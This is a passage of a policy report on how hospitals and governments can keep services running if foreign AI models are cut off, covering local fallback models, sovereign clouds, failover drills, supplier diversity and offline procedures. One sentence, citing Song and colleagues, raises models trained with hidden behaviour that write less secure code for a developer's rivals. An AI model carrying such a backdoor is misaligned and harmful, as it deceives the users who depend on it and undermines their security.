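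Before evaluating a compressed version of GLM-5.2, CAISI repeated two of the developer's published tests to check that neither the compression nor a wrong setting had impaired the model. A hospital could usefully copy this method on a small scale, with a few hundred old consultations for which doctors have already approved the notes.

The hospital also needs working copies of its documents, user list and sign-in system inside the country, as the Gulf data centres and Amazon's sign-in arrangements showed. These copies are usually small and cheap to store, but keeping them up to date is harder. A copy made last spring will not include the patients and doctors who have arrived since.

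### Disconnected clouds

A customer that cannot manage all this can buy a "sovereign" cloud from a large American company. Meinhardt and colleagues examined the products that NVIDIA, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI sell as sovereign and concluded that they often change the form of dependence without ending it.

In the simplest version, the American company still owns and runs the computers, but adds controls over where data goes and who can read it. Microsoft, for example, lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud and withdraw them at any time. This stops Microsoft from reading the data but would not keep the service running if Microsoft had to close the account. Microsoft and AWS have promised to go to court against any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues see this as an admission that the controls leave customers exposed to American law.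 A court case would also come too late if the provider obeyed at once, as Anthropic did in June.

In another version, a local company operates the cloud with the American company's technology. Its staff could keep the computers running after a foreign order, but would still need the American company for updates and new licences. AWS has instead built a European cloud isolated from its worldwide systems. This should remove the reliance on Virginia for sign-in and management, but the cloud still belongs to an American parent company.

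Products that need no outside connection give the strongest protection. Google sells an "air-gapped" version of its cloud that can run its Gemini models on the customer's premises, which is the closest thing to a local copy for a buyer who needs a closed frontier model. It would keep working if a cable broke, and a foreign government would find it harder to shut off than an API. But the buyer still depends on the supplier for repairs, spare parts and new versions, and what happens when the licence expires depends on the contract.

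No vendor appears to have published a test in which such a cloud served ordinary users for weeks with no outside contact. Meinhardt and colleagues compare what companies offer but not how the products perform when cut off. Sovereign versions also cost more and are more complicated to run. Before signing, a buyer can ask the vendor to show that the system works for a month with the outside link unplugged, including when certificates expire, a disk fails and a new employee needs an account.

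### What failover tests have shown

There are a few published timings for failover, the switch from a failed service to its backup. Hyperstack's copy of K3 answered its first request 11 minutes after the software started, then used two tools and read an image. Instructions from vLLM and Lambda both allow up to an hour for K3 to load. These times come from engineers working on machines that were already installed, with no users waiting.

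An eleven-minute wait would be fine for clinical notes but far too long for emergency calls. A service that can't wait needs the local model loaded and running all the time, which follows AWS's principle of static stability. The operator then only has to redirect requests.

The cheapest way for a hospital to keep a local fallback model ready is to use it for a small share of its daily work. The hospital could send it 2% of routine requests and compare the corrections that doctors make to each model's notes. With 5,000 requests a day, the local model would handle 100, and a fault that affects one request in 200 would have a 95% chance of appearing within six days. Daily use would also show when a software update or an expired certificate had broken the connection.

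This would not test the fallback under full load. Lambda's long waits came from only 32 simultaneous requests, and a cutoff would bring thousands at once. Operators can test for that load by replaying a recorded busy hour at full speed, preferably at night.

A full drill would cut the hospital's outside connection for a whole shift and have the usual staff work with the local model. The hospital would need doctors ready to take over, and should start with a clinic where a delay harms nobody. The drill should measure the minutes until the first usable answer, the share of requests that failed, the errors that staff caught and the length of the queue at the end of the day. It should also include switching back to the foreign model, because the records created on the local system must transfer to the main one without duplicates or gaps.

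## Policy comparison: local models, several suppliers or guaranteed access

A local fallback can replace a foreign model if somebody has tested switching to it. A country can also buy from several foreign suppliers, negotiate a promise of continued access, or keep staff and offline procedures that work without a model. Each option protects against some kinds of loss of access better than others.

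| Remedy | Broken link | Order refusing access | Provider's withdrawal or outage | Damage to the data centre | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local fallback | Yes | Yes, if it needs no approval from the foreign company | Yes | Yes, unless the local site is the one damaged | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars for a national system |
| Several foreign suppliers | Only if a working route reaches one of them | Only if one is outside the order | Yes | Yes, if another has spare chips | Extra safety cases, integration and regular tests |
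| Negotiated guarantee | No | Partly, through notice or an exemption | Partly, through notice | Partly, through priority at another site | Little money, but possibly political concessions |
| Staffed or offline procedures | Yes, but slower | Yes, but slower | Yes, but slower | Yes, but slower | Salaries and practice time every year |

The most common failure, a provider outage, is also the cheapest to protect against. In Wu's register, Anthropic and OpenAI each had disruptions up to about 5% of the time, or some 440 hours a year. At that rate, independent disruptions would overlap for about 22 hours a year. The true overlap is probably larger because AI companies often rent from the same cloud suppliers.

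The local option costs more. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a nationally controlled inference system for government and critical infrastructure would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Each model adapted to a national language would add single-digit millions, and people who can test and run the models would add tens of millions a year. These are rough orders of magnitude. For a country of ten million, chips at two sites to handle the most essential tenth of text requests would cost at most about $8 million, not counting long reasoning. Most of the inference system's cost would therefore have to come from buildings, power, staff and a wider range of uses. Even at the top of its range, the system would cost far less than a frontier cluster of 100,000 chips, which costs $3 billion to $5 billion.

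Staff can cost more than computers. Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 claims a day and a caseworker can decide ten by hand. Keeping 80 caseworkers, enough for 800 claims a day, would cost $3.2 million a year at an illustrative wage of $40,000. If only one claim in five is urgent, and the office decides in advance which claims can wait, 20 caseworkers would be enough, at $0.8 million a year.

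### Combining the remedies

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend combining remedies so that a country doesn't have to predict which failure will come next. An organisation would use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries, plus an open-weight model that runs in its own country. It would store the weights itself, because a hosting service can shut down as easily as an API. Governments would add the withdrawal of a model to their national risk registers and to infrastructure operators' continuity plans.

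One objection is that export controls on software fail in the end, as American restrictions on encryption did in the 1990s. Woodward and Rogoyski accept this, but reply that a control can take months or years to fail and does harm in the meantime.

The advice to use suppliers under different governments is hard to follow for frontier models, because the second government would have to be China's and a European hospital is unlikely to send patient records to a Chinese API. It could run a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers, but that model would then be both its second source and its local fallback. For routine work such as clinical notes, it could instead rent a model from a smaller developer elsewhere, such as Mistral in France or Cohere in Canada.

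Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain can pay for local inference, testing and talent, but not for continuous access to American frontier models, which requires diplomacy. The British government has committed £2 billion to expand public computing twentyfold by 2030. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

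### What a guarantee could promise

Governments already negotiate security of supply in energy and defence. For AI, Woodward and Rogoyski propose published criteria for restricting a model, consultation before a restriction begins, exemptions for allies, and remedies for customers who lose access. The June 2026 order offered foreign users none of these. A guarantee would be most valuable for cyber defence, where open-weight models still clearly trail and so make a poorer fallback.

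Guaranteed access may require political concessions. The United Arab Emirates obtained advanced American computing by accepting export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Most governments also have little to offer in return. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest bargaining with strengths such as Taiwan's chip factories and the Dutch company ASML's chipmaking machines. A country without such an asset would have to negotiate as part of a group.

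A guarantee of access also has to hold in an emergency, when a government may be tempted to break it. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that whoever controls the computing and the models can ignore the rules when they matter most if the other side has no fallback. The paper recommends that countries pool a small amount of computing, enough to make their dependence reversible. By this argument, a local fallback is useful even if it is never used, because it lets a government refuse bad terms.

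### How much to own

Hardly anybody in this debate recommends self-sufficiency, which Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls "a logistical impossibility for most countries". The dispute is about how much of its AI supply a country should own. In *Is AI sovereignty possible?*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) argue for what they call managed interdependence. A government would list its dependencies at each layer, from minerals and chips to models and staff. It would then fix the ones it can, spread the rest across suppliers, and insist on systems that customers can move between providers. They worry mainly that going further would be wasteful. A national system may cost more, perform worse and be underused, and incompatible national systems would split the market.

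Meinhardt and colleagues similarly advise governments to build capacity at home where it is critical and to use foreign capacity where it is efficient.

Song and colleagues, writing for the Tony Blair Institute, warn that giving up frontier AI would threaten a country's sovereignty. A state that cannot use the best systems would fall behind in defence, growth and public services, and would end up depending on states that can. But they also want enough domestic computing to keep health care and national security going if foreign access fails. Their warning is a reason not to make hospitals use a weaker domestic model every day, but it still allows hospitals to keep one ready. A hospital that sends 2% of its routine requests to a local model would lose little of the benefit of frontier AI.

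Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, makes the strongest opposing case. He argues that countries must fully control critical AI, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*. Cohere's customers can run its models on computers that the company cannot reach, so it cannot revoke the service. Yet Gomez also says that few countries can own every layer of the technology and that they need several partners.

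Financial interests may affect both positions. Gomez sells the product he recommends. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are donors to the Brookings Institution, which published the report by Tanner and colleagues. The Stanford institute behind Meinhardt's brief has received money from NVIDIA, Google, Microsoft and AWS, and one of the brief's authors is a consultant to Google. Both institutions say donors do not influence their findings. NVIDIA sells chips to both foreign clouds and national data centres, so it gains either way.

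### What governments have bought

The *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tracks government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. To be included, a project needs a documented government commitment, a stated national interest and a substantial public contribution. Where the budget is public, that means at least $2 million for computing, or $250,000 for a model or dataset. The computing must be in the country or its region. CNAS leaves out contracts that only buy access to commercial AI.

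By June 2026 the index listed 184 projects in 67 countries, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). The April edition listed 139, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a consensusdrift post by one of the index's authors. Only 41 projects date from the first half of 2026, so at least four of the 45 additions were older projects that the researchers had missed.

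CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* reports that more than three-fifths of the projects disclose a foreign partner, and that four-fifths of those involve an American company. About half of the projects therefore have an American partner. NVIDIA supplies chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. CNAS concludes that national data centres built to escape American clouds only shift a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another.

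The effect of losing access depends heavily on which layer of the AI system is foreign. A cloud company can close an account in an evening, but if the United States stopped selling chips to a country, the ones already installed would keep running until they failed. The country would have months or years to respond if it had spares. Without them, a single failure could stop a large model that only just fits on one server.

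This advantage disappears if a foreign company also runs the data centre. The index lists Oracle, an American company, as the operator of Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion Sovereign AI Cloud, which has more than 4,000 NVIDIA chips. Brookings (2026) describes another Emirati arrangement, in which the local company G42 owns the infrastructure and Microsoft controls operations. Both services might survive a broken cable, but an American order to the operator could stop them.

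The partner figures probably understate foreign dependence. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between April and August. But the index lists only South Korean partners for A.X K1, a language model that SK Telecom trained on NVIDIA chips, even though CNAS's definition of a partner includes the maker of a project's main hardware.

The index also doesn't show whether a project could replace a foreign service. It includes projects that governments have only announced, and its spending totals combine planned and actual spending. Modest models can still be useful. Switzerland trained its Apertus model from scratch, and the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents. CNAS reports that Apertus does this better than Meta's Llama Scout.

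### When the local data centre burns

On 26 September 2025, a battery caught fire at the South Korean government's data centre in Daejeon and 647 public systems went offline. South China Morning Post's *South Korea faces digital firestorm after data centre blaze* reports that the customs, police and fire agencies were among those affected. By 11 October, engineers had restored 238 systems of a revised total of 709, according to Asia Business Daily's *238 Systems Restored After NIRA Fire... Recovery Rate at 33.6%*.

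The state owned the building and employed the staff, and no foreign government or cable was involved. But none of the 96 systems the fire destroyed had disaster recovery, according to Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*. One was G-Drive, where officials stored their work. Officials considered its 858 terabytes virtually unrecoverable, Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire* reports.

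The weakness is taking years to repair. The interior ministry wants the most important systems to recover from a disaster within an hour, according to 최 (2026), in *공공정보시스템 1시간내 복구...국정자원 대전센터 폐쇄*. ZDNet Korea reports that the ministry plans to set up disaster recovery for 97 major systems by 2028 and close the Daejeon centre in 2030. In July 2026 the government offered another contract, worth 11 billion won (roughly $8 million), to design recovery systems, according to 한 (2026), in *공공시스템 재해복구 설계 확대…정부, 110억원 사업 추가 발주*.

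Ukraine sent state records abroad so that missile strikes on a ministry's servers would not destroy them. The law had required much state data to stay in the country, but parliament changed the rules days before the Russian invasion of February 2022. Amazon then sent portable storage devices and said by the end of the year that it had moved about ten petabytes, nearly twelve times what South Korea lost with G-Drive.

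The two cases call for keeping one copy of a service abroad, in case of fire or war at home, and another at home, in case a broken cable or a foreign order cuts off the foreign one. Estonia has tried to reduce the legal risk of the foreign copy by keeping backups of essential state data in Luxembourg, under a treaty that protects the servers much like an embassy. A country that wanted the same protection for AI would also need chips at the foreign site.

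### Pressure on Chinese open-weight models

A foreign government cannot switch off a model that a hospital has already downloaded, but it can make newer models harder to get. The Austrian foreign policy institute oiip argues that smaller states can still use advanced AI mainly because open models catch up quickly. Many of the best open models are Chinese.

In July 2026, after reports that the United States might restrict open-weight models, an association of small technology companies wrote to the government on behalf of 179 founders and member companies. The association accepted stricter rules for services run by companies in rival countries, but not for public weights that customers run at home. Two days later, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Meta and others defended open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite case in Washington that week.

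Even a restriction that applied only to American users could affect people in other countries. A foreign company that sells to the American government might drop Chinese models to keep its contracts. Hugging Face is also an American company, so an order could cut off the usual source of model weights.

The security concern has some basis. Song and colleagues warn of models with hidden behaviour, and of models that write less secure code for a developer's geopolitical rivals. Running a model's weights domestically prevents the developer from reading requests, but does not remove flaws introduced in training. Such a flaw poses less risk in a hospital's AI scribe, whose notes a doctor checks, than in an agent that changes a power company's software.

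A country can hedge by storing one Chinese and one American open-weight model, though it would have to test both. A ban on Chinese models would have little effect on most national projects at first. Of the 25 model projects in the CNAS index that disclose their base model, 14 use Meta's Llama, and Chinese models appear in only six countries.

### Services designed to work offline

South Korea's disease control agency lost its reporting system for 32 days after the Daejeon fire. It told doctors to report the most dangerous diseases to its telephone hotline. Within a day it also had an online form for the next two classes of disease, with only the essential fields. Staff at local health centres filled in the form from faxes and telephone calls. The forms recorded 3,913 cases of the main diseases, about 95% of the 4,098 in the official system after its repair. Part of the gap came from cases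 that laboratories confirmed later. The agency collected weekly flu and COVID-19 reports through Google Forms, so a foreign cloud service helped to replace a domestic data centre.

Shops in the Nordic countries have a more deliberate version of such a service. Normally the customer's bank approves each card purchase online. When the connection is down, the chip in the card checks the PIN and signs a record of the purchase, which the terminal stores and sends once the connection returns. The bank cannot check the balance, so somebody has to accept the loss when a few customers don't have the money. Limits on amounts and types of goods keep that loss small.

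Norway's domestic card scheme, BankAxept, has an offline reserve of this kind, which shops have used in ordinary outages. Sweden relies on Visa and Mastercard, so it had to arrange its offline service with foreign companies. In 2025 its central bank agreed with the payments industry that by July 2026 customers should be able to buy food, medicine and fuel offline during outages of up to seven days.

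A service that uses AI could copy this method. A clinic could record consultations, write three-line notes and leave the clinical codes for later. A benefits office could repeat last month's payment to existing claimants, correct mistakes afterwards and assign its few caseworkers to urgent new claims. As with the cards, managers would have to decide beforehand what counts as essential, how long the reduced service may last and who pays for errors. The comparison is imperfect because a benefits decision requires judgement, while a stored payment is a simple record. Ordinary payment outages also last only hours, so they are a weak test of a seven-day limit.

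### Cables and repair ships first

Some people would spend the money on internet connections instead. A broken cable stops payments, telephone calls and email as well as AI, and broken cables caused the long national outages on record, such as Tonga's 38-day outage. The 20 new repair ships in Constable and colleagues' forecast would cost about $3 billion, less than the budget of Abu Dhabi's Sovereign AI Cloud.

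New cable repair ships would not help with a government order or a provider outage, which are the failures that have cut customers off from AI models. Each country also has a reason to let others pay for a ship, since it would serve the whole region. A cable to one country avoids that problem but is expensive for a small population. Tonga's second international cable costs about A$520 per resident, and Australia and New Zealand are paying for it.

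For a remote island with one cable, a second connection is still the better first purchase, because a local model cannot replace the connection that remittances depend on. Adding a small model on a few laptops would cost little more. A large country with many cables gains less from another cable and more from a local fallback.

Governments can also shorten outages without new ships by issuing repair permits in advance, and cable owners can do so by booking a ship at the first fault, as Matsu's operator did in 2022.
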